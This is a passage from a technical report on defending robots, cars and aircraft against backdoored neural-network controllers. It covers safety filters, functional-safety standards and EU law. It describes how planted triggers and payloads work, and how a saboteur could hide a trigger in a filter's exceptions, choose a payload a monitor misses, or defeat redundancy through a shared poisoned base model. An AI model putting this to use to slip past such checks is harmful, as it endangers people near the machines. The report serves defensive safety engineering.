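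Exceptions to a safety filter need the same scrutiny. Auto GCAS, which prevents F-16 fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Each exception has good reasons. Without a working navigation system, for instance, the recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But the filter offers no protection in these situations, so a saboteur could place the trigger in one of them. A shop robot has to touch its charger to dock, so engineers are tempted to switch off the distance check during docking, which is where the published trigger lies. A low speed limit during docking is safer than no limit.

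The filter also has to bring the system to a safe state in time, even with the delays of its own sensors and processor. If those delays add 0.2 seconds in the braking example, the limit falls from 1.64 to about 1.35 m/s.

### When stopping is not safe

A wheeled robot can usually brake and wait, but an aeroplane can't. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in clear airspace as a safe state for fixed-wing aircraft, and a set of collision-free orbits for spacecraft. These are weaker safe states than a standstill. A circling aeroplane needs room and fuel and must eventually land, so either the backup controller must be able to land it or someone must take over.

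*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a Bentham's Gaze summary of the work on neuron activity, proposes giving the driver of a self-driving car immediate control when the detector finds a trigger. This works only if the driver is alert and has time to act. In May 2016, for example, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while a cockpit warning sounded and the instructor shouted over the radio. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

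Auto GCAS is a Simplex design with a human pilot as the unverified controller. It predicts the path the aircraft would take in a fixed recovery manoeuvre, a roll to level wings and a 5 g pull-up, and starts the manoeuvre when that path would come too close to the terrain. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. Auto GCAS protects only against hitting the ground, for which one short manoeuvre is enough. An aircraft with a backdoored controller might also need protection against stalling, running out of fuel or hitting other aircraft, and the manoeuvre that avoids one danger can cause another. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine manoeuvres.

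### The cost of needless interventions

Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots could switch the system off, so it could prevent collisions only if they trusted it. One pilot said during development that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off.

A 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out what they would tolerate. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have reacted. The same margin may not suit a machine without a pilot. Hobbs and colleagues note that far more false alarms are acceptable in lift doors, because a passenger can nearly always take the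 stairs, while failing to detect someone in the doorway is dangerous.

The shop robot's braking filter would rarely interfere, because normal commands are well below its limit. For a goal 4 m away, the original rule commands 0.8 m/s, and the filter would reduce that only with less than 32 cm of clear floor. It would slow the robot more often in a crowded aisle, or if the filter assumed weaker brakes. Operators should log every intervention, including how much it changed the command and how close the danger was, so they can adjust the limits and find out whether certain places or objects keep setting off the filter.

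Monitors have no such gap, because they raise an alarm about behaviour that is merely unusual. It is therefore better for an alarm to lower the speed limit temporarily than to stop the robot. If each alarm limited the robot to 0.3 m/s for ten seconds, one false alarm every two seconds, as in PolicyGuard's Q-Inception tests, would keep it from ever returning to full speed. One false alarm every five and a half hours would slow it for less than a minute a day.

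## How functional-safety standards classify hidden faults

The shop robot's safety filter could break unnoticed, because the robot drives normally as long as its controller gives sensible commands. Functional-safety standards have long dealt with hidden faults like this, and a backdoor may seem to belong in the same class. The class determines what evidence an assessor demands.

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Engineers list the hazards, such as unintended acceleration, and set a safety goal to prevent each one. They then grade how much rigour each goal needs, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to 4 in IEC 61508 and from automotive SIL (ASIL) A to D in ISO 26262, where 4 and D are the strictest. An ASIL depends on how badly people could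 be hurt, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and how well the people involved could still avoid harm. A backdoor that makes a car accelerate therefore falls under the same goal and ASIL as a broken transistor with that effect, but engineers have to handle the two causes differently.

### Latent faults

*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance, 2016) uses an electric power steering system to explain the fault classes of ISO 26262. A driver chip controls the current to the steering motor, and if it lets too much through, the motor can turn the wheels on its own. The estimated rate of this failure is 28 FIT (failures per billion hours). In a chip with no safety mechanism, this would be a single-point fault, a hardware fault that violates the safety goal by itself.

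This system's safety mechanism is software that checks whether the measured current is plausible and, if it isn't, opens a relay that cuts the power. The mechanism catches an estimated 90% of these failures. The other 10%, or 2.8 FIT, are residual faults, which get past the mechanism and violate the safety goal by themselves. The 25.2 FIT that it normally catches violate the safety goal only if the mechanism has also failed, for example because the relay is stuck. The stuck relay is a multiple-point fault, which is dangerous only in combination with another independent fault.

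A multiple-point fault is latent if no safety mechanism detects it and the driver doesn't notice it within a set time. A stuck relay can be latent because the car still steers normally. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) describes another case, in which a steering computer compares three sensors. A drifting sensor looks healthy but gives wrong readings. The two good sensors outvote it at first, but if a second one drifts, the two bad sensors outvote the good one.

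The latent-fault metric measures how well a hardware design avoids such faults:

$$\mathrm{LFM} = 1-\frac{\sum\lambda_{\text{latent}}}{\sum(\lambda-\lambda_{\text{single-point}}-\lambda_{\text{residual}})}$$

Each λ is a failure rate, and the sums cover all the safety-related hardware. Suppose the total is 1,000 FIT, of which 10 are single-point and residual faults and 50 are latent:

$$\mathrm{LFM} = 1-\frac{50}{1{,}000-10} \approx 94.9\%$$

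ASIL D requires at least 90%, so the design passes. But ASIL D also requires the rate of dangerous random hardware failures to be below 10 FIT. The design's single-point and residual faults total 10 FIT, so it would fail this requirement if they all violate the same safety goal.

A companion figure, the single-point fault metric, is 1 minus the share of the total fault rate that comes from single-point and residual faults (*ACCESS*, 2024). Here it is 99%. The metric counts every multiple-point fault as harmless, and *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* suggests this is probably why the standard has a separate metric for latent faults.

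Loading a backdoored network onto this hardware changes neither figure, so a supplier could truthfully report 94.9% for the backdoored controller. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the hardware analysis treats faults as infrequent and random. A backdoor has no such failure rate, because it is in the weights from the start and doesn't develop through wear.

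A backdoor in an unprotected controller doesn't fit the definition of a latent fault either. Siemens, which sells software for testing chip designs, notes that latent defects by definition cause no failure individually. The backdoor needs only its trigger to cause a failure, and a trigger such as a mug on a table or a robot at its charger isn't a second fault. The same distinction appears in ISO 26262 for brakes, where a failure may cause no hazardous event until the driver brakes, but braking is a normal situation in which the fault takes effect.

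A backdoor is more like a latent fault when a safety filter guards the controller, because the payload then causes an accident only if the filter has also failed. A backdoor in a monitor is similar, because a monitor that stops detecting people when the trigger appears does no harm until the controller makes a mistake. Engineers can reasonably call these faults latent in the everyday sense, but they still can't count them in the metric. The standard's multiple-point faults are also independent, whereas a saboteur may be able to disable the filter and trigger the payload at the same time.

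### Why there is no proof test for a trigger

IEC 61508 deals with dormant hardware faults partly through proof tests, in which technicians run a safety function at set intervals to check that it still works. For example, an emergency valve in a chemical plant may stay open for years and rust in place. Closing it once a year shows whether it would close in an emergency.

If a device develops dormant faults at a rate λ, and a test every T hours finds and repairs all of them, the share of time during which the device is broken is about

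$$P \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

because a fault has existed for half the interval, on average, when the test finds it. Suppose the shop robot's filter develops dormant faults at 1,000 FIT, or one per million hours. With a yearly test it would be broken 0.44% of the time, and with a daily test 0.0012%. Staff could do the test by putting a box in the robot's path and sending a command that is too fast. The steering system in In Compliance's example has an automatic version. Every time the car starts, it checks that the relay switches on and off. The relay can still fail later in the same trip, or in a way that the check doesn't detect.

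Nobody can test a controller for an unknown trigger in this way. The technician can command the valve to close, but a tester can't deliberately present a trigger they don't know. Repeating a test is also less useful for a network than for a valve. A valve may rust between tests, while the network's weights stay the same, so it gives the same commands for the same inputs. Testing new random inputs each year would improve the statistical bound on failures but wouldn't rule out a trigger.

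A daily check of the weights' signature would reveal later tampering. A later test can also encounter a trigger condition that didn't exist earlier, such as the date in the compressor code reportedly found in Newag trains, although a test held every June would never have encountered that one. Proof tests are most useful for the safety filter, because they keep it working without anyone having to know the trigger.

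### Systematic faults

ISO 26262 defines a systematic fault as one that causes failure in a deterministic way and that only process or design measures can prevent. A typical example is a wrong sign in a line of code. It causes the same error in every copy of the program whenever that line runs under the same conditions, so replacing the computer with another of the same design doesn't remove the fault.

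This describes a backdoor well. The switch from normal behaviour to the payload is built into the weights, so every robot with those weights has it. A policy that chooses its actions partly at random may not produce the payload every time, but the trigger changes the action probabilities in the same way whenever it appears.

Engineers can use records of many relays to estimate how often relays fail. Such records are much less useful for design faults, which are present either in every copy or in none. An article in *In Compliance* concludes that probabilistic methods cannot model systematic failures. This is disputed. Butler and Finelli model software failures as random, but they also conclude that testing can't demonstrate the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

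The standards specify how engineers should develop software, with stricter requirements at higher levels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the principle behind ISO 26262 as the idea that developing software with adequate rigour reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. This approach doesn't focus on measuring error rates. *Review and Assessment of the ISO 26262 Draft Road Vehicle* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012) had already criticised the standard for substituting good software engineering for software safety, but added that other industry standards do the same. The criticism is stronger when sabotage is possible, because a process designed to catch honest mistakes depends on people following it honestly.

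### Why copies fail together

Redundancy works well against random hardware faults. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, gives the example of two processors whose outputs the system compares at every cycle. An error goes undetected only if both processors fail in exactly the same way, which is unlikely if their faults are random and independent.

Two copies of the same backdoored network fail identically. When both receive the trigger, both command ten times the normal speed, so a comparison of their outputs detects no fault. Microchip, a chip manufacturer, states in its safety documentation that basic redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures.

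This also limits a common way of meeting a high ASIL. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), engineers can meet an ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B elements under certain conditions. One condition is that the elements are sufficiently independent, so two copies of the same network do not qualify.

Networks from different suppliers may not be independent either. If two of three suppliers fine-tuned the same poisoned base model, their networks could outvote the third, sound network, just as the drifting sensors outvote the good one. A simple hand-written filter from another supplier, with its own sensor, is much more likely to be independent.

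### Where the processes don't fit machine learning

The development processes in these standards were a poor fit for trained models from the start. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined the standard's first edition, which listed 75 software techniques, 34 of them for individual software units. About 40% of those 34 made no sense for a trained model. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes can't apply to a network, which has no variable names.

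The lack of a complete specification for learned controllers is a bigger problem. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify a component's behaviour completely and check each development step against that specification. A training set contains only examples, which don't specify what the controller should do in every other situation.

In their 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the standard's methods remain usable in two cases, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly.

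| Case | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but people can't interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

The shop robot belongs in the second row because its original hand-written rule can serve as a specification, but nobody can read the network's weights. Nearly all the testing methods still apply, but they are likely to miss a rare trigger. The verification methods that no longer apply include inspections and walkthroughs, which can expose a hard-coded coordinate in ordinary software. A robot driven by a vision-language-action model usually has neither a complete specification nor readable weights, and the report gives no figure for that combination.

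Salay and colleagues also argue in their 2017 paper that hazards from a faulty reward function fit the existing guidelines of ISO 26262, because engineers can trace them to a fault. On this reading, a backdoor planted through the rewards is an ordinary systematic fault. They add that faults in machine learning can only raise a component's error rate, so the usual analysis of wrong outputs is enough. This is formally true but not much use against backdoors. The shop robot's three-part trigger would raise the error rate by only 1 in 5.76 million, and an average rate doesn't show that all these errors occur under one condition that someone chose.

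Their recommendations have held up better. They suggest fault tolerance for high ASILs, such as redundant recognisers with different models and training sets, or a "safety envelope" that restricts the learned component to known safe behaviour. They also advise against using a single trained model for the whole path from sensor data to steering commands, an approach much like that of vision-language-action models.

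### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with deviations from it. But a car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed, for example if its camera software doesn't recognise a trolley in low sunlight. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers these cases and states that they are particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning.

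The underlying weakness is a functional insufficiency. It can be a gap in the specification, such as having no rule for a police officer directing traffic, or a limit on performance, such as the failure to recognise the trolley. The triggering condition is the circumstance that turns this weakness into hazardous behaviour, which in the trolley example is the low sun.

The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios, then improve the function or restrict its use. They also have to look for unknown hazardous scenarios and judge how much risk remains. After release, they continue the search by monitoring the function in the field.

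Waymo's recalls follow this pattern. In the school-bus case, field monitoring revealed a previously unknown hazardous scenario. In the flooding case, the functional restriction was to keep cars off roads with a raised risk of flooding.

This approach suits triggers that nobody planted because it doesn't require a broken part or a programming error. It is less suitable when someone is trying to cause a failure, because ISO excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use from the standard. ISO refers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security weaknesses to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

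The exclusion reflects a limit of the method. Developers can accept some remaining unknown scenarios if they are rare enough in traffic, but rarity doesn't protect against an attacker who can create such a scenario at will.

The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is open to dispute. ISO 21448 says functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but it provides separate measures for them. The distinction is especially unclear for a learned controller without a complete specification, because an assessor can't easily tell whether a wrong command deviates from the intended function or the developers never defined that function properly.

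Assessors could also disagree about whether ISO 21448 covers a planted trigger that ordinary traffic sets off. One might apply the standard because the failure looks the same on the road as an accidental one, while another might exclude the trigger as a cybersecurity threat. Excluding it is closer to the standard's text, but applying the standard is safer in practice, because an engineer who finds a strange failure rarely knows at first whether someone caused it deliberately.

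### The best available class

A planted backdoor fits best under "systematic fault", and most unplanted triggers fit best under "functional insufficiency with a triggering condition". "Latent fault" is the wrong class for both, although its name sounds the most fitting, so a safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough) shouldn't use the latent-fault metric as evidence against backdoors.

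Classifying a backdoor as a systematic fault doesn't determine whose intentions count. ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. Volkswagen's engine software did what its designers intended, so by that definition it wasn't malfunctioning. Buyers therefore need their own specification, including what the machine must never do. For the shop robot, it could prohibit speeds above 0.05 m/s near the charger, so that a supplier can't defend a speed ten times higher as part of the design.

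The class also does not account for sabotage. A saboteur may know the development process and choose a trigger that its tests don't cover. Process evidence therefore has to show where the data, weights and training tools came from, and the buyer still needs an independent safety filter in case that evidence is false.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 formally apply only to road vehicles, so using their classes for a shop robot is an analogy. The classes may change, because ISO has marked both ISO 21448 and the vocabulary of ISO 26262 for revision.

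## What standards and laws on AI and security add

Engineers wrote IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 for conventional hardware and software. Newer documents deal with machine learning directly, and some mention poisoned training data. They help an assessor decide how much of a machine's safety may depend on a learned component, but none offers a way to show that a controller has no backdoor.

### Classes and usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

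ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the most useful of these documents for a buyer. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. Because TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements, an assessor could not check a supplier's claim of "conformity with TR 5469".

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing functional-safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. Nobody knew of suitable methods for class III when the report came out. The shop robot's hand-written rule belongs in class I. Its neural-network clone is probably class II, because it has only five inputs and a verifier may be able to cover their whole range. A vision-language-action model is hard to place anywhere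 but class III.

The report combines the class with a usage level, which describes what the AI does. The examples in the table are not from the report.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions | A camera network that stops a robot when it recognises a person |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that reports worn brakes to a technician |
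| B1, B2 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions by the resulting function | A program that proposes test scenes (B2) |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A controller that determines how often a safety filter must act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A route planner that engineers have fully separated from the filter |

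At level D, engineers can apply the concepts of existing standards to any class. At every other level, the report has no suitable set of requirements for class III. Under the report, engineers can therefore use a class III controller only if they move the safety function out of the network and separate the two well enough to meet level D.

A backdoor makes that harder to argue. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act (the demand rate), and a backdoor's payload does this. IEC 61508 grades a safety function by its probability of failing when needed if it has to act at most once a year, and by its dangerous failures per hour if it has to act more often. With one dormant fault per million hours and a yearly test, the shop robot's filter is broken 0.44% of the time, which on this figure alone is in the range for SIL 2.

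If an attacker can set off the payload every hour, nearly every filter fault will soon lead to an accident. With λ for the fault rate, T for the test interval and d for the demand rate, the accident rate is roughly

$$d\cdot\frac{\lambda T}{2}\ \text{ for rare demands,} \qquad \text{but at most } \lambda = 10^{-6}\text{ per hour}$$

A rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour qualifies only for SIL 1, so the same filter drops one level. Daily tests wouldn't help much, because the payload would usually occur before the next test. But if only random faults disable the filter, the rate can't rise above λ however often the attacker tries. Engineers should therefore grade a filter that guards an untrusted controller by its failures per hour.

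### What the report offers against a planted trigger

TR 5469 distinguishes malicious inputs that break the software, such as a message that overflows its memory, from inputs that make the model compute a wrong output while the software runs correctly. Existing IT security standards cover the first kind. The report states that best practice for conventional systems is not sufficient for the second kind, which includes triggers. According to a note in clause 8.5, the report covers how to keep a system safe despite an AI-specific threat, but not how to control malevolent action arising from a cybersecurity threat.

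The same clause suggests that developers can sometimes omit protection if the only possible victims are also the only possible attackers. That is reasonable for someone who tampers with their own lawnmower, but it doesn't apply to a supplier's backdoor, which endangers the people near the machine rather than the supplier.

Clause 10 favours an architecture that tolerates failures over one that relies only on better AI. It describes a monitor that switches to a conventional backup, a supervisor that keeps commands within safe limits, and redundant networks whose outputs are combined by voting. It also warns that a supervisor's simple limits can restrict a network so much that the machine merely follows the limiter, which removes the reason for having the network. A monitor may use AI itself, but its developers then have to consider whether it is independent enough of the system it monitors.

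The report recommends making redundant networks diverse, for example by using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. The list doesn't include pretrained models, which otherwise diverse networks may share. The report also allows an argument, supported by simulation, that redundant networks have no common cause of failure. A simulation without the trigger would support that argument even if both networks had the same backdoor.

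A conventional backup is not always available. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) notes that a conventional controller might not reliably handle the image data that a network divides into meaningful regions. This is a serious problem when the safety function has to recognise a person in a picture. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by measuring something simpler, such as the distance to the nearest object.

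On training-time attacks, TR 5469 recommends pruning, with more confidence than the evidence allows.

Clause 10.3.5 comes closest to describing a backdoor. It warns that developers who rent computing power from a third party have less control over their data. An attacker can then poison the data in a way that local testing misses, because the network behaves correctly on normal test data and the problem stays dormant. The clause suggests combining pruning with light retraining on locally protected data. But the benefit the report names is that the network becomes less sensitive to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. A network can become more robust to small alterations and still respond to a trigger trained into it.

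### The requirements that are still in draft

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will set requirements for use together with the applicable functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence* from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 will give guidance, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI. Part 3 will contain examples and some general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety, according to BSI. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The hydrogen paper, from October 2026, still lists the specification as a committee draft.

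IEC 61508 is further along. The edition in force dates from 2010, and the third will state which AI it covers. The draft scope of Part 1, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, includes class I software, and class II software when combined with the additional requirements of TS 22440. It doesn't include class III software, although a note allows a SIL for the hardware that runs it. The draft scope of Part 3, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, is less clear because a garbled sentence names all three classes. That sentence is too unclear to support a supplier's claim that the standard covers a class III controller.

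National committees voted on the draft of Part 3 between February and May 2025 (IEC, 2025). The final vote closed on 13 November 2026, and the part was still listed as in development (IEC, 2026). Part 1 was at the same stage. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, but it also dates the committee vote to early 2026, about a year too late, so its forecast may be out of date. If the third edition appears before TS 22440, it will refer developers of class II controllers to unpublished requirements.

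The new edition will do little directly about sabotage. According to IEC, the requirements on AI and security in Part 1 cover only the hazard and risk analysis, and Part 1 refers to outside guidance for the rest. The software part may help more because it adds requirements for tools that developers use offline. A training library is arguably such a tool, so an assessor could ask for evidence about the kind of component that Vyas and colleagues infected.

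### Road vehicles

The equivalent for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a publicly available specification. It covers the risk of undesired behaviour from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. An output insufficiency is an inadequate result from a model even though nothing is broken. Most unplanted triggers would count as output insufficiencies, while a backdoor fits better under systematic errors.

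Developers use it alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), they first decide which parts of ISO 26262 still apply to the AI and which need tailoring. They then derive safety requirements for the AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several sources for these requirements, including the range of inputs the system must handle and weaknesses found during operation.

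The specification's main contribution here is to give a dataset its own life cycle, with a safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. A buyer can use this structure to demand evidence of who made each recording and who could have changed it. But the scope doesn't mention attacks, and no main chapter is about security. A developer could therefore analyse a dataset for gaps and wrong labels without asking whether a contributor was honest.

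ISO has marked the specification for revision. In February 2026 it registered proposals for a Part 1 on definitions and concepts and a Part 2 on general requirements, according to ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026). Work on a separate report about methods and metrics began in June, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

### Autonomous products and aircraft

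UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to provide a safety case and an independent assessment. It lists topics the case must address but doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a technology. This suits the backdoor problem because the developer has to state what the machine's safety depends on. An assessor can then ask whether each claim would still hold if the network's supplier were dishonest.

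Aviation regulators and engineering bodies are developing a process for certifying learned components. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and opened them for comment. SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint development standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was then still a draft, so a supplier who claims to follow it should name the version. The first edition is meant for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards. A flight controller trained by reinforcement learning would fall outside it, even if its weights no longer changed.

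### How a backdoor falls between two teams

Most companies have separate safety and security teams, each with its own standards. For a car, the safety team uses ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, while the security team uses ISO/SAE 21434 to work out who might attack which part of the vehicle, how, and with what result. Industrial security teams use IEC 62443 to divide a plant into zones and grade each zone's protection by the skill and resources of the attacker.

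Suppose both teams review the shop robot. The safety team lists "moves too fast near the charger" as a hazard and looks for accidental causes, such as a faulty sensor or a gap in the training data, leaving deliberate causes to the security team. The security team checks the wireless connection, the update channel and the signing keys. It finds a correctly signed file from an approved supplier and no way for an outsider to replace it. Both teams can do their reviews competently without either one asking what the approved supplier trained the network to do.

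IEC TR 63069 gives guidance on coordinating safety and security work. Its central idea is a security environment, an area where effective security measures are already in place. Safety engineers can then assume those measures work, which keeps their task manageable. But a backdoored neural network already contains the attack when it is delivered into that area.

The draft of IEC 61508 edition 3 only partly closes the gap. According to BSI's description of the scope, safety engineers must consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during the hazard and risk analysis, across all relevant phases of the life cycle. The standard doesn't cover precautions to stop unauthorised people from damaging the system, and refers users to IEC 62443 and IEC TR 63069 for security guidance. The word "unauthorised" is a poor fit for a backdoor planted by the supplier, because a supplier who trains the controller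 is authorised to set every weight.

A simple remedy is to list "the delivered weights contain a planted trigger" in the hazard analysis as a cause of each dangerous movement, and to make one person responsible for that entry. The security team can then supply evidence about the supplier and the training process, while the safety team works out what the machine would do if that evidence were false.

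### European law

The EU's AI Act is unusual among these texts because it explicitly covers data and model poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data ("data poisoning") or of pretrained components used in training ("model poisoning"). These attacks include many of the ways a backdoor gets into a controller, such as through a poisoned base model. But the article sets no test, and a company can comply by taking suitable measures without showing that no backdoor remains.

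The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses in the system. The supplier is not a third party to its own product, so this wording offers less protection against the supplier than against an outsider. A buyer who suspects the supplier therefore needs a contract that allows independent inspection.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses listed directly in the AI Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Cars and aircraft have their own approval rules, so Article 15 applies to them only indirectly, when the EU writes its requirements into those rules. A robot manufacturer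 has to check the amended text to see which duties come from the AI Act and which from machinery law.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, well before those dates. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in that software. This record can help a buyer detect tampering after delivery, but it won't reveal a backdoor that was in the weights from the start, because there is no intervention to record.

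The regulation has a stricter rule for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not cause actions beyond the defined task and movement space. This rule suits backdoors because it limits what the machine may do, whatever the cause. It is unclear whether the rule covers a network that stops learning before delivery, but a buyer can put the same limit in the contract so that it applies either way.

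### How a safety case can state the claim

Because of the limits that Goldwasser and colleagues proved, a safety case for the shop robot shouldn't contain the sentence "The controller has no backdoor." It can instead limit what a backdoor could do:

> Whatever the learned controller commands, the robot moves no faster than 0.05 m/s in the charging area. Elsewhere, it stops before reaching any obstacle the laser scanner detects, provided the obstacle approaches at no more than 1.5 m/s.

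An assessor can check this claim without knowing anything about the network's weights. The table lists the evidence it needs.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every command passes through the filter | A proof of the filter's code, and a wiring plan that shows it directly before the motors | A component that changes commands after the filter |
| The filter knows where the robot and the obstacles are | Tests with dark, low and shiny objects, and an independent marker for the charging area | An object that the scanner can't detect |
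| The robot brakes as assumed | Braking tests with the heaviest load and worn tyres | A wet floor |
| The filter rarely fails | Its dangerous failures per hour, and records of proof tests | Someone who disables it deliberately |
| The controller's supplier can't change the filter | Separate suppliers, signing keys and update channels | A maintenance account that reaches both |

The case should also include signatures, failure-free trials and searches for triggers, under a separate heading. They make an accident less likely, and the case should give each result with its conditions, such as "no failure in 30,000 independent trials from the operational profile" or "no trigger found among patches of up to 5 by 5 pixels". An assessor can then check whether the main claim still holds without any of this evidence. If it doesn't, the case relies on the supplier's honesty and should state this.

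*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a related argument for cars, in which the AI may fail without warning but a monitor detects the failure and brings the car to a safe state. The argument depends on diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the monitor detects. Developers can estimate this share for accidental failures, but the estimate doesn't apply to sabotage. A saboteur can choose a payload that the monitor misses, a weakness that a limit on commands doesn't have.

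Developers can't make such a clear-cut claim about some machines. For example, no simple filter can determine whether a kitchen robot is picking up a knife for a good reason. The developer can limit the arm's force, speed and reach, or keep people away while the robot works, and should claim only the protection those measures provide. If the remaining harm is unacceptable and nobody can limit it, more tests of the network won't make the safety case valid.

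Developers have to repeat the trials and searches whenever the network changes. The ISO/PAS 8800 chapter on operation provides for regular re-evaluation of the argument and renewed approval after retraining. The case also has to list what it doesn't cover, which for the shop robot includes the standstill payload.
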